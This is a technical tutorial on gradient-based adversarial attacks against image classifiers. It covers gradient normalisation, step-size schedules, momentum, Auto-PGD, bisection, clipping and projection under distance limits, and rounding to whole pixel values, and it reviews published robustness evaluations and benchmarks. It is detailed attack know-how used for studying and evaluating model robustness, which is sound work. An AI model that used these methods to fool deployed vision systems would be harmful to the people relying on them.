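```

Here ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. With L2 distance, g·d equals the length of g times the length of d times the cosine of the angle between them, so for a given length of d it is largest when d points along g. With L∞ distance, each pixel can move by up to α independently, so every pixel should move the full α in the direction that raises the objective, even if its gradient entry is tiny.

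Each rule is best only for its own distance. If an attacker who wants a small L2 distance uses the sign of the gradient, scaled to an L2 length of α, the objective rises by α‖g‖₁/√n instead of the best possible α‖g‖₂, where n is the number of pixel values. This is about 80% of the best possible rise when the gradient's entries are normally distributed around zero, but about 10% when 1% of the pixels share nearly all of the gradient equally.

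The two rules also define α differently. An L2-normalised step has an L2 length of α, while a sign step that moves all n values by α has an L2 length of α√n, or about 55α for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. In AI Village's online tutorial *Gradient Attacks*, the sign step looks clearly more effective than an L2-normalised step with the same α. Much of that advantage may come from the sign step being about 55 times as long.

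### Why the raw gradient stalls

Ordinary gradient ascent multiplies the gradient by a constant and adds the result to the image, so its steps shrink when the gradient does. The linear model from the hand-worked run has a weight vector of length 4. If the attack starts at a target probability of 0.000001, the margin is −13.8. The gradient of p_t has length 4p_t(1−p_t), which is 1 at p_t = 0.5. With a multiplier of 0.25, the raw step is therefore as long as a normalised step of α = 0.25 at p_t = 0.5, and shorter everywhere else.

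| | Raw gradient × 0.25 | Normalised gradient, α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the first step | 0.000001 | 0.25 |
| Rise in the margin from the first step | 0.000004 | 1 |
| Steps to raise p_t to 0.000002 | about 125,000 | 1 |
| Steps to raise p_t to 0.95 | about 250,000 | 17 |

The raw attack uses half of its steps to raise the target class's probability from one in a million to two in a million. A larger multiplier on the gradient does not help, because it makes later steps too long. With a multiplier of 62,500, the first step has the intended length of 0.25, but the third has length 10.3, more than twice the 4.2 that the image needed to move in total.

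Attacking the log-odds margin instead of the probability removes the worst of this, because the margin's gradient does not vanish. In a deep network, though, the gradient's length still varies from image to image and along the path. AI Village measured loss gradients on a handful of CIFAR-10 images and found L2 lengths from 0.003 down to 0.000002, a 1,500-fold range, so no single multiplier suits both the longest and the shortest gradients. Normalised steps changed the label far more often than raw steps, which mostly failed.

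The same mistake has made published defences look strong. Pintor and colleagues re-evaluated two defences, on 100 images each, whose designers had used PGD without normalising the gradient. One, by Yu and colleagues, detects adversarial examples by measuring how much the model's decision changes around an input. Its robust accuracy was 77% under the original attack of 50 unnormalised steps and 1% under an attack with normalised steps. The robust accuracy of the other, the model with a rejection class from the previous section, fell from 75% to 3%.

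Pintor and colleagues made changes other than normalisation in both cases. For the first defence, they also doubled the number of steps to 100, which would probably have achieved little without normalisation. If the gradients were as long as the longest that AI Village measured, 50 unnormalised steps with a step size of 0.01 would move the image by at most 0.0015, and 100 steps by at most 0.003, while the evaluation allowed each pixel to move by 0.031. For the second defence, they increased the number of steps and changed the loss so that the attack avoided the rejection class. They do not say whether they also restored normalisation, so the drop from 75% to 3% is weaker evidence for the effect of normalisation.

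An attack usually runs on many images at once, and it has to normalise each image's gradient separately. The tutorial's code does this by flattening each image's gradient into one row and rescaling every row to length one. If the code instead divides every gradient by the length of the whole batch's gradient, images with larger gradients move further. In a batch of two images with gradient lengths of 0.003 and 0.000002, the second would move by less than a thousandth of α. In a batch of 256 images with equal gradients, each would move by α/16. The measured robustness of an image would then depend on which other images were in its batch.

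Normalising each image's gradient separately also stops the batch size from changing the step length. Many training losses average over the batch, which divides each image's gradient by the batch size. Without normalisation, an attack on a batch of 256 images would therefore take steps 256 times shorter than the same attack on one image.

### What normalisation costs

When the gradient contains nothing but rounding error, a normalised step still moves the image a distance α, but in an essentially random direction. In the 784-pixel linear model, a random step of 0.25 typically changes the margin by 0.25 × 4/√784 = 0.036, and is as likely to lower it as to raise it. A step of the same length along the true gradient would raise it by 1. After 1,000 random steps, if clipping does not interfere, the image is about 7.9 from where it started and looks heavily attacked, but the margin has typically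 changed by only about 1.1, in either direction.

With raw gradients, the same numerical failure would leave the image nearly unchanged, which is easy to notice. Normalising removes this warning. It also hides when the gradient shrinks to zero, the usual sign that an attack has reached a maximum.

The remedy is to record the gradient's length before dividing by it, and to compare the actual rise in the margin at each step with the predicted rise. Under the linear approximation, the predicted rise is α‖g‖₂. In the hand-worked run this is 0.25 × 4 = 1, and the actual rise is also 1. If the two are close, the step is short enough for the linear approximation to hold. If the actual rise is much smaller than predicted, or negative, either the step is too long or the gradient is wrong. Repeating the step with α divided by 10 usually separates these cases, because a correct gradient of a smooth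 model gives a rise close to the prediction once the step is short enough, while a gradient made of noise does not. The check adds little computation, since the loop already calculates the margin at every image it visits.

### Overshooting the threshold

The loop tests the confidence only after whole steps, so it may pass the threshold by up to one step. In the hand-worked run, the exact distance to a confidence of 0.95 is 1.472. With α = 1, the margin is 1.06 after one step and 5.06 after two. The attack returns a distance of 2.0, which is 36% too large, and a confidence of 0.994.

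A smaller step reduces the largest possible error but not necessarily the actual one. In this run, step sizes of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05 all give a distance of 1.5, because 1.5 is the first multiple of each after the crossing point. The error also distorts comparisons between models. With α = 1, two straight-line runs that cross the threshold at 1.05 and 1.95 both have a measured distance of 2.0, while runs that cross at 0.95 and 1.05 have measured distances of 1.0 and 2.0.

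Bisecting the last step removes nearly all of this error for a few extra forward passes:

```
lo ← last image below the threshold
hi ← first image at or above the threshold
repeat 8 times:
    mid ← (lo + hi)/2
    if p_t(mid) ≥ c:  hi ← mid
    else:             lo ← mid
return hi
```

Each pass halves the interval that contains the crossing, so eight passes reduce the largest possible overshoot from α to α/256. In the run with α = 1, they reduce the distance from 2.0 to 1.473. The passes need no gradients, so when the path is straight, a long step followed by bisection takes less computation than many short steps.

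In a deep network, the confidence may cross the threshold more than once within the last step. Bisection then finds one of the crossings, not necessarily the first. If the path has bent, it is better to set lo to the original image than to the last image below the threshold. Every other point on the straight line from the original to the final image is closer to the original. The confidence starts below the threshold on this line and ends above it, so a crossing must exist, and bisection can only shorten the reported distance. The longer interval needs a few more passes for the same precision.

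### Steps that cannot settle

Near a maximum of the objective, steps of fixed length can carry the image back and forth across the peak until the attack reaches its step limit.

An attack that jumps back and forth across a peak in the margin can fail even when the peak is above the threshold. Suppose that the margin peaks at 3.1, just above the 2.94 needed for a confidence of 0.95, and that it falls by 16u² at a distance u from the peak. With a step size of α = 0.25, the attack may jump between two points that are each 0.125 from the peak. The margin at both is 3.1 − 16 × 0.125² = 2.85, so the attack never meets the threshold. With α = 0.125, one of the two points is at most 0.0625 from the peak, so the margin there is at least 3.0375 and the attack succeeds. Halving the step size cuts the largest possible shortfall from the peak to a quarter.

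With thousands of pixels, the more common problem is a narrow ridge, where the objective rises slowly along the top and falls steeply on both sides. On either side, the gradient points mostly across the ridge and only slightly along it, so a fixed step keeps jumping from one side to the other and makes little progress along the ridge.

This may explain a result by Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*. They trained image classifiers by reinforcement learning, in which the network guesses a label and is rewarded if it is right. They then attacked the classifiers with an untargeted L2 attack, using 250 normalised steps of 0.3 and a distance limit of 7.0. On CIFAR-10, a six-layer network trained this way was still 55.77% accurate under the attack, compared with 5.00% for the same network with ordinary training.

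Most of that robustness was not real. The reinforcement-learning network kept 65.52% accuracy under the L2 attack with a limit of 3.5, but an L∞ attack with a limit of 16/255 reduced it to 4.18%. Changing all 3,072 input values by 16/255 gives an L2 distance of 3.48, so every adversarial example from the L∞ attack was also within the L2 limit. The L2 attack had therefore missed adversarial examples for at least 61% of the test images.

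Zou and colleagues compared consecutive gradients by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The similarity was about 0.8 for the ordinary network and −0.2 for the other. They attributed the failure to these unstable directions and to the gradients being smaller. Gradient size is a less convincing cause, because a small gradient does not shorten a normalised step.

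Steps that jump across a ridge would produce negative similarity, and rerunning the L2 attack with shorter steps would test this explanation. The cause could also be in the code. Some attack code sets a minimum for the gradient length it divides by, to avoid dividing by zero. This shortens L2 steps when gradients are extremely small but leaves sign steps at full size.

### Steps that are too short in total

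If the threshold is farther away than the step size times the step cap, the attack cannot succeed, however good its gradients are. In the hand-worked run, a cap of five steps would stop the attack at a distance of 1.25 and a confidence of 0.89, and the image would count as robust.

In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) found that the step size explained why ten steps of PGD had done less damage than a single sign step in their earlier work, even though PGD is supposed to be the stronger attack. They repeated the comparison with five step sizes on a small neural network that detects intrusions in network traffic records from the UNSW-NB15 dataset. They rescaled each feature to a standard deviation of 1 and averaged the network's accuracy over L∞ limits from 0 to 0.30, so a lower average means a stronger attack.

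| Attack | Step size | Farthest the steps can reach | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sign step | the whole limit | the whole limit | 0.713 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.776 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.761 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.724 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 0.05 | the whole limit | 0.679 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 0.10 | the whole limit | 0.674 |

With ten steps of 0.01, PGD could move at most 0.10, a third of the largest limit of 0.30. It became the stronger attack once its steps were long enough to reach that limit. Rajhans and Khawarev wrote instead that the ten steps add up to the full 0.30 and that PGD falls short only at small limits, where the projection cuts its steps off. They also called the effect specific to rescaled tabular data, although the same arithmetic applies to images.

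They recommend dividing each distance limit by the number of steps to get the step size. Dong, Liao and colleagues use the same rule in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*. This is the shortest step that can reach the edge of the permitted region, and the attack gets there only if every step moves in the same direction. The two strongest settings in the table allowed a total movement of 0.5 and 1.0, well above the limit of 0.30.

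A confidence-threshold attack has no distance limit that can be divided into steps, so the step cap has to allow more movement than the attack is likely to need. Göpfert and colleagues, for example, allowed 1,000 sign steps of 0.004, a total of four times a pixel's full range, so their cap was very unlikely to have limited the attack. If a few trial runs meet the threshold at distances between 0.5 and 5, a step size of 0.05 and a cap of 400 steps would allow a total movement of 20, four times the largest distance seen. A second run with half the step size and twice the cap then shows whether the settings matter. If successes or distances change noticeably, the steps were still too long.

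### Schedules and momentum

A fixed α has to be large enough to cover the distance and small enough to settle near a maximum. A schedule that starts with long steps and shortens them can do both. Common schedules reduce the step size linearly or along a cosine curve to nearly zero by the last step. Either halves the total distance the steps can cover compared with keeping the initial α throughout.

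Schedules that shrink α faster can bring back the problem of too little movement. If α halves every ten steps, the step lengths add up to less than 20 times the initial α, however many steps the cap allows. With an initial α of 0.25, the attack could never reach the confidence threshold if doing so required moving more than 5 from the starting point.

Schedules of this kind also require the length of the run to be known in advance, but a threshold attack stops as soon as it succeeds, which may be after 6 steps or 600. If the schedule spreads the decay over 1,000 steps, the first few steps are nearly full length. An image that needs only those steps overshoots by nearly as much as with a fixed α, so bisection is still worthwhile.

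Momentum addresses the zigzag across a ridge. Instead of following only the latest gradient, the attack keeps a running sum of past gradients and steps along that. Dong and colleagues gave this form of the update, with v for the running sum and μ for the weight of the past:

```
v ← μ · v + g/‖g‖₁
x_adv ← x_adv + α · v/‖v‖₂      (or α · sign(v) for L∞)
```

Suppose the normalised gradient alternates between (0.1, 0.995) and (0.1, −0.995), where the first coordinate runs along the ridge. Each step of a plain attack then moves only 0.1α along the ridge. Two consecutive gradients sum to (0.2, 0), and rescaling this sum gives a full step of length α along the ridge.

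The update normalises twice. Dong and colleagues first divide each gradient by its length before adding it to the sum, because they noticed that gradients vary widely in size between steps. Without this division, one large gradient could outweigh all the others. The second division sets the length of the step, as in the original loop.

"Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum" supports momentum mainly for attacks on models other than the one that supplied the gradients. It tested 1,000 ImageNet images, using ten untargeted sign steps and a limit of 16 grey levels. On Inception v3, which supplied the gradients, the attack succeeded on 100% of the images even without momentum, so momentum could not raise the rate. On Inception v4, the same altered images succeeded 22.8% of the time without momentum and 48.8% with it. A white-box threshold attack uses the gradients of the model it is meant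 to fool, so these figures are weak evidence of how much momentum would help it.

Any attack whose objective can fall as well as rise should keep the best image it has produced. If a threshold run ends at its step cap, the attack may have passed a peak several steps earlier, leaving the last image with a lower margin. Storing the image with the highest margin requires only memory, and the attack can restart from it with a shorter step.

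### Auto-PGD's halving rule

Auto-PGD combines these remedies and shortens its steps only when progress slows. Croce and Hein designed it because ordinary PGD uses the same step size whether it runs for 25 steps or 1,000, and whether or not the loss is still rising. With Auto-PGD, the user chooses only the number of steps.

The first step size is 2ε, twice the distance limit and so long enough to cross the whole permitted region. Auto-PGD follows the gradient under the chosen norm and adds a momentum term, which gives the new step a weight of 0.75 and the previous movement a weight of 0.25. At fixed checkpoints it halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

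1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the objective.
2. The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the best value found has not improved since then.

The first condition detects an attack that keeps overshooting a maximum. The second detects one that cycles, where most steps may raise the objective but none exceeds the earlier best value. After halving the step size, the attack restarts from the best image so far.

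The checkpoints become more frequent as the run goes on. In a run of 100 steps, they come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The long first phase lets the attack explore the permitted region before it concentrates on one part of it. If the attack halves the step size at every checkpoint, the last step size is ε/128.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD that had the same number of steps. These used step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, each with and without momentum. The version with momentum and a step size of ε/4 was most often the strongest of the six. The table gives average robust accuracy over 43 models, where lower means a stronger attack.

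| Loss | PGD with momentum, step ε/4 | Auto-PGD | Models on which Auto-PGD beat all six versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% | 32 of 43 |
| Logit gap | 50.42% | 49.46% | 37 of 43 |
| Difference-of-logits ratio | 50.47% | 48.53% | 35 of 43 |

The last column is a hard test because it compares Auto-PGD with the best of six PGD versions on each model. Auto-PGD lost mainly on models where PGD did best with the extreme step size of 2ε. Croce and Hein attribute this to gradient masking, in which a defence makes gradients useless without removing the adversarial examples. Very long steps may work on such a model because they sample distant parts of the permitted region, which Auto-PGD stops doing as its steps get shorter.

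The gain in average robust accuracy is only 0.8 to 1.9 percentage points. Changing Auto-PGD's loss from cross-entropy to the difference-of-logits ratio lowered the average by 5.5 points, so the choice of objective mattered more than the step rule. But the fixed step size used for comparison had already worked well across many models. A guessed step size may do much worse on a new model, and Auto-PGD removes the need to guess.

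More steps did not make up for a fixed step size. In another test, Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps at seven step sizes, from 2ε down to ε/100, on adversarially trained models for MNIST and CIFAR-10. The loss levelled off after a few steps at all but the smallest step sizes, and the smallest did not give better final results. Auto-PGD reached a higher loss for every step budget from 25 to 1,000. With a larger budget, its loss rose more slowly at first but ended higher because it explored for longer.

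The threshold loop can borrow the halving rule, although it has no ε from which to set the first step size. A simple version checks progress at regular intervals:

```
after every 20 steps:
    if fewer than 15 of them raised the margin:
        α ← α/2
        x_adv ← the image with the highest margin so far
```

In the linear run every step raises the margin, so this rule would never shorten the steps. In the example with the peak at 3.1, about half of the steps lower the margin, so the rule would halve α at the first checkpoint after the jumping started, and the attack would meet the threshold soon afterwards. The restart changes the meaning of the step count, since the final image may be only a few steps from an image that the attack reached much earlier.

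### Which attacks find the smallest changes

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest comparison of these design choices. It tested 102 implementations of gradient attacks from six software libraries and the original authors' code. The tests used five CIFAR-10 models and, for a smaller selection of attacks, four ImageNet models. Each attack could make at most 2,000 passes per image, forward and backward combined, which is enough for 1,000 ordinary steps of one forward and one backward pass. The benchmark counted the passes itself and kept the closest adversarial example the attack found, even if the attack's own code would have returned a worse one.

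To compare fixed-budget attacks with minimum-norm ones, Cinà and colleagues ran each fixed-budget attack at ten different limits. They doubled or halved the limit until they had one at which the attack succeeded and one at which it failed, then bisected between them. The ten runs had to share the 2,000 passes.

They scored each attack by how close it came to the best known result. For each image, they took the smallest distance that any of the attacks had found. These distances give a curve of robust accuracy against the distance limit for an ideal attacker, which falls to zero at some limit ε₀. The optimality score compares areas under such curves between 0 and ε₀:

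```
score = (a·ε₀ − area for this attack) / (a·ε₀ − area for the best known results)
```

Here a is the model's accuracy on unaltered images, and a·ε₀ is the area for an attack that finds no adversarial example within ε₀, which scores 0. An attack that always matches the best known distance scores 1. For example, if a is 0.9, ε₀ is 2 and the best known area is 0.6, an attack with an area of 0.84 scores (1.8 − 0.84)/(1.8 − 0.6) = 0.8. The final score is the average over all models for the dataset.

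For L2 distance on CIFAR-10, DDN ("decoupling direction and norm") ranked first with a score of 92.9%, and Auto-PGD had the same score to one decimal place. DDN uses the gradient only for the direction of each step and adjusts the size of the total change separately. For L∞ distance, a targeted version of Auto-PGD ranked first with 97.6%.

Nearly all the attacks in the top five for each distance normalise the gradient or use a related linear projection, so the step size does not depend on the gradient's length. No first-placed attack uses a fixed step size. Most of the strongest attacks reduce it on a schedule or when progress stops, and only a few use momentum or Adam.

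A fixed step size can still work well. Kurakin and colleagues' basic iterative method, which Croce and Hein describe as a fixed-step attack, came third for L∞ distance on CIFAR-10 with 94.6%, three points behind the winner. The search over limits may have helped, since an attack whose step size is proportional to the limit takes shorter steps as the limit shrinks.

The rankings also do not isolate the effect of normalisation or step size, because the attacks differ in many other ways. Even two implementations of the same attack could score very differently. For L1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes to all the pixels, the original Auto-PGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 and the ART library's version about 26%. Cinà and colleagues traced the gap to ART's default of five random starts instead of one, which used up the passes before the search had reached small limits. For L2 distance on ImageNet,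 the original Auto-PGD scored 36.2% and the AdvLib library's version 95.9%. The original used cross-entropy, while AdvLib's version used the difference-of-logits ratio.

Cinà and colleagues ran only untargeted attacks, apart from those that try several targets and keep the best result, and they left nearly all settings at their defaults. Their score favours attacks that find the smallest change producing any wrong label. An attack that must raise one chosen class to a confidence of 0.95 has to continue after the label changes, so the benchmark does not show which step rule reaches that threshold at the smallest distance.

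## Clipping, distance limits and rounding to whole pixel values

A normalised step has length α, but clipping the image or enforcing a distance limit can then shorten it. Saving the result as an image file changes it again, because the file stores pixel values as whole numbers.

### Clipping as projection

If a step takes some pixel values outside the range from 0 to 1, clipping them gives the nearest valid image. Let y be the image after the step. The nearest valid image z minimises the sum of squared differences (y_i − z_i)². Each term involves only one pixel value, so each z_i can be chosen separately. It is y_i if that is valid, and otherwise the nearer of 0 and 1. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019) gives the general solution as max(l_i, min(y_i, u_i)), where l_i and u_i are the lower and upper limits for that value, here 0 and 1.

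Mathematicians call a move to the nearest permitted point a projection. The loop is therefore PGD with the valid range as its only limit.

### Blocked pixels

A pixel is blocked when it is already at one end of the range and the gradient points beyond that end, as when a step would darken a black pixel. The loop normalises the gradient before it clips, so blocked pixels take up part of the step length α, and clipping then removes that part. If blocked pixels hold a share f of the squared gradient norm, the image moves a distance of only α√(1−f).

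The gain in margin shrinks more than the step length. With f = 0.75, the step is half as long and the gradient over the free pixels is half as steep, so the margin rises a quarter as much as it would with the full step.

| Share f on blocked pixels | Step length, as a share of α | Rise in margin, clipping only | Rise in margin, blocked pixels dropped first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
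| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

MNIST digits are an obvious case because they are light strokes on a black background, and Tanay and colleagues point out that the outer pixels are not active in any image. Take the 784-pixel linear model from the hand-worked run, in which all weights have the same magnitude. Suppose that 600 pixels are black, that the attack would darken half of these if it could, and that the other 184 pixels can move freely. Then 300 of the 784 pixels are blocked, which gives f = 0.38. Each step of 0.25 raises the margin by 0.62 instead of 1, and the run takes ten steps instead of six to reach a confidence of 0.95.

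The exact distance to the threshold also grows, from 1.47 to 1.87, because the smallest change that would reach it would require making some pixels darker than black. The attack isn't at fault for this increase, since no valid image closer than 1.87 reaches the threshold.

At f = 1, clipping cancels the whole step. The image and its gradient then stay the same, so the two-line version of the loop runs forever. A check for a zero gradient doesn't catch this, because the gradient may be large. In a linear model, the stall means that no valid image has a higher margin, since every pixel that matters is already at its best value. In a deep network, it means only that the gradient indicates no small valid change that would help.

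The remedy is to drop the blocked pixels before normalising:

```
g ← gradient of m at x_adv
for each pixel value i:
    if (x_adv_i = 0 and g_i < 0) or (x_adv_i = 1 and g_i > 0):  g_i ← 0
if ‖g‖₂ = 0: break
x_adv ← clip(x_adv + α · g/‖g‖₂, 0, 1)
```

The code has to repeat the test at every step, because a pixel becomes free again when its gradient changes sign. With momentum, the code should apply the test to the running sum instead of the latest gradient, and reset the sum to zero for blocked pixels. Otherwise the sum for a blocked pixel keeps growing, and the pixel stays blocked long after its gradient has reversed.

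Clipping still reduces the change to any pixel that would otherwise pass its limit. To restore the full step length α, the code can use bisection to find a multiplier s at which clip(x_adv + s·g, 0, 1) lies exactly α from x_adv. This requires no further passes through the network, but it works only if the pixels that can still move have enough room left.

The remedy reduces the number of steps more than it reduces the distance. With short steps, clipping alone moves the image in the same direction but more slowly, so both versions reach the threshold at about the same distance. The difference in speed matters when the number of steps is capped, because the slower version may reach the cap before the threshold. Sign steps avoid the problem because each pixel can move by α regardless of whether other pixels are blocked.

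### Avoiding clipping with a change of variables

Carlini and Wagner compared clipping after each step with two alternatives. One puts the clipping inside the objective, so that the optimiser adjusts unclipped values and the network receives clipped ones. If a value rises above 1, the network's output no longer depends on it, so its gradient is zero and gradient descent has no signal to bring it back, even when that would help.

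The other alternative replaces each pixel value by a function that cannot leave the range:

```
x_i = (tanh(w_i) + 1)/2
```

With the change of variables, the attack adjusts w_i, which may take any value. In the MNIST experiment, all three methods succeeded every time when the objective was the logit gap. The mean L2 distance was 3.41 with clipping after each step, 3.47 with the change of variables and 4.11 with clipping inside the objective. When the objective was the target probability, the success rate was 71% with either form of clipping and 55% with the change of variables.

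The change of variables suits optimisers such as Adam, because clipping can disrupt their internal averages, but it works poorly in the threshold loop. The slope of x_i with respect to w_i is 2x_i(1−x_i), which is 0.5 for a mid-grey pixel, 0.02 for a value of 0.01 and zero for pure black. Black pixels therefore barely change at first, even when the gradient would brighten them. A step of fixed length in w also has no fixed length in the image, so α no longer sets how much the image changes at each step.

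### Adding a distance limit

An L∞ limit is easy to add. Each pixel value may move by at most ε from its original value x_i and must stay between 0 and 1, so its permitted range runs from max(0, x_i − ε) to min(1, x_i + ε). Clipping to this range is again an exact projection.

An L2 limit is harder to enforce because it applies to all the pixels jointly. The usual method shrinks the total change to length ε if it is too long, then clips each pixel to the valid range. The result always satisfies both limits, since clipping moves each value back towards the original. But it isn't the nearest permitted point, and the change can end up shorter than ε.

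Suppose an image has two pixels with values 0.9 and 0.5, the maximum pixel value is 1, the L2 limit is 0.5, and the proposed change is 0.6 to each pixel. Shrinking the change to meet the L2 limit leaves 0.354 for each pixel. The first pixel can increase by only 0.1, so clipping reduces the change to (0.1, 0.354), which has length 0.367. More than a quarter of the permitted distance is unused, although the second pixel could have moved further. The exact projection onto the set of changes that satisfy both limits is (0.1, 0.490), with length 0.5.

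Reversing the order nearly solves this. Clipping first gives (0.1, 0.5), and shrinking the result gives (0.098, 0.490). Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, say this order at least finds a permitted point.

```
d ← clip(x_adv + α · g/‖g‖₂, 0, 1) − x
if ‖d‖₂ > ε:  d ← d · ε/‖d‖₂
x_adv ← x + d
```

To compute the exact projection, code multiplies the proposed change by one number, clips each value, and adjusts that number by bisection until the resulting change has length ε. *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization* (2019) derives exact projections of this kind for several norms, including L2.

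An iterated L2 attack usually loses less length than the example suggests, because the next step pushes the perturbation outwards again. If the two-pixel attack keeps taking steps of 0.1 with equal gradients, shrinking before clipping each time, the perturbation settles at a length of about 0.488 instead of 0.5.

The problem is much worse for L1 distance. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, proved that projecting onto the L1 limit and then clipping never uses more distance than the exact projection, and uses strictly less under weak conditions. In their simulations, when a step changed fewer than about 50 values, projecting and then clipping landed far inside the limit, while the exact projection stayed on its edge. SLIDE, an established L1 attack, changed 31 values at a time, so it could not easily reach large parts of the permitted region. The exact projection requires little more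 than sorting the values, and it improved nearly every attack tested on two CIFAR-10 models.

Croce and Hein also worked out the best single step under both the L1 distance limit and the valid pixel range. Without the valid range, an L1 attacker would put all the allowed change into the one pixel with the largest gradient. With the range enforced, the attacker takes the pixels in order of gradient size and moves each to the end of its range until the total change reaches the distance limit. Blocked pixels can't move, so this is the L1 counterpart of dropping them before normalising. For a distance limit of 12 and random images about the size of CIFAR-10's, the best step changes about 25 values.

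Their full attack combined exact projection with adaptive step sizes and an early phase under looser limits. With 100 steps and a limit of 12, it reduced one model's robust accuracy to 27.1%, compared with 32.3% for SLIDE, though only part of that gain comes from the projection.

Whatever the norm, the limits should be enforced at every step of the attack. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, added a cap on the change to any single value to three L1 attacks. Enforcing the cap by exact projection at every step gave a success rate up to 88 percentage points higher than clipping the finished image. Clipping at the end removes part of the change, and the attack cannot make up for it elsewhere. Across 18 combinations of attack, model and dataset, enforcing a cap of 32 grey levels or fewer at every step kept at least 95% of the original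 success rate.

In a few of those combinations, the success rate rose under the tighter limit, for example from 97.38% to 98.26%. A smaller permitted region can't contain more adversarial examples, so the attack with the looser limit must have missed some. Shirian and colleagues also attribute such cases to the optimiser.

Some attacks account for the valid pixel range when choosing a direction, instead of correcting the step afterwards. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (2017) observed that the main attacks of the time enforced the range only by clipping, and gave fast algorithms for finding the smallest valid change that fools a linear approximation of the model. The attack in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) repeats a similar calculation at every step. If no valid image lies on the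 approximate boundary, the attack moves towards the corner of the valid range closest to that boundary.

### Clipping in the wrong units

Many models expect inputs normalised by subtracting a mean from each colour channel and dividing by a standard deviation. ImageNet models commonly use a mean of 0.485 and a standard deviation of 0.229 for red, so valid red values run from −2.12 to 2.25.

If the attack works on these normalised values but clips them to the range 0 to 1, pixel values can only lie between 0.485 and 0.714. Black becomes mid-grey and white becomes light grey at the first step. The model may well change its answer because of the washed-out colours rather than the adversarial perturbation.

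Using the red limits for every channel is a subtler mistake. Blue has a mean of 0.406 and a standard deviation of 0.225, so the red lower limit allows blue values as low as −0.07, which is about 18 grey levels below black and can't be stored in an image file.

Normalisation also rescales distances. An L2 change of 0.5 in normalised units is about 0.11 in pixel units, so a limit or step size copied from a paper that uses pixel units would be more than four times too small if applied in normalised units.

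Making the normalisation the first layer of the model fixes this. The attack then works only on pixel values from 0 to 1, and backpropagation handles the conversion. Carlini and Wagner state all their distances on this scale. Running the clipping line on the original image without taking a step checks the limits. If the image changes, they are wrong.

### Rounding to 8 bits

Most image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so neighbouring levels are 1/255 (about 0.0039) apart on a scale from 0 to 1. The loop works with much finer values, and saving its output in such a file rounds each value to the nearest level.

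A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values. An L2 change of 0.5, spread evenly, moves each value by 0.5/√150,528 = 0.0013, about a third of one grey level. If the original values were whole levels, rounding would return each value to its original level, and the saved file would be identical to the original.

Real changes vary in size from pixel to pixel, so some remain after rounding. The table is based on the assumption that the changes follow a normal distribution and are proportional to the gradient of a linear model.

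| L2 change of 0.5 before rounding | 32 × 32 colour image | 224 × 224 colour image |
|---|---|---|
| Number of values | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Typical change per value | 2.3 grey levels | 0.33 grey levels |
| Values that rounding resets to the original | 17% | 87% |
| L2 change after rounding | 0.504 | 0.545 |
| Share of the rise in margin that survives | nearly 100% | 76% |

Rounding hardly affects the attack on the small image. In the large one, it removes a quarter of the attack's effect and makes the overall change slightly longer, because the pixel values that still change do so by a full level. If the attack had raised the target's probability from 0.05 to 0.95, rounding would reduce it to 0.82. An attack that stopped just past the decision boundary could fail after rounding, which is one reason to aim for extra confidence.

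Truncating is worse than rounding. Common array libraries drop the fraction when they convert decimals to 8-bit integers, so a value that the attack lowered by a hundredth of a level falls by a whole level. About half of the values in the large image would drop by one level, producing an L2 change of 1.08, twice the size of the attack. Code should therefore round 255·x before converting it.

In *Walking on the Edge*, Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019) measured the effect of rounding on their own untargeted L2 attack, using Inception v3 and 1,000 ImageNet images. All four versions of the attack computed 100 gradients per image and succeeded on almost every image.

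| When the attack rounds | Mean L2 distance |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.16 |
| After every step, with step lengths adjusted for rounding | 0.28 |
| After every step | 0.32 |
| Only at the end | 1.43 |

Zhang and colleagues concluded that an attack should round often, so that later steps can compensate. The advice is sound, but the last figure probably exaggerates the benefit. When the original pixel values are whole levels, rounding to the nearest level can at most double the change, so it could not have turned 0.16 into 1.43. Truncation could have done so, since lowering half of the 268,203 values by one level gives an L2 change of 1.44.

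### Optimising for the saved file

The simplest approach is to run the attack as usual, round at the end and repair the image if rounding has undone the attack. Carlini and Wagner made the repairs with a greedy search that changed one pixel value at a time by whole levels, and the search never failed. They counted an attack as successful only if the rounded image still fooled the model. In an extreme case, they made Inception v3 misclassify an image by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel value.

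Rounding inside the loop needs some care, because it can cancel a short step completely. For an image of 299 by 299 pixels, Zhang and colleagues calculated that rounding wipes out almost any step with an L2 length below 0.1, so they lengthened shorter steps to that minimum. The threshold loop can keep its short steps if it stores an unrounded copy of the image and uses the rounded one only for measuring:

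```
x_file ← round(255 · x_adv)/255
stop when m(x_file) ≥ ln(c/(1−c))
g ← gradient of m at x_file
x_adv ← clip(x_adv + α · g/‖g‖₂, 0, 1)
```

Small changes add up in x_adv until they are large enough to move a pixel value in x_file to the next whole number. The loop stops only when the model's confidence in the target class reaches the threshold on x_file, the image that will be saved. The distance to report is between x_file and x.

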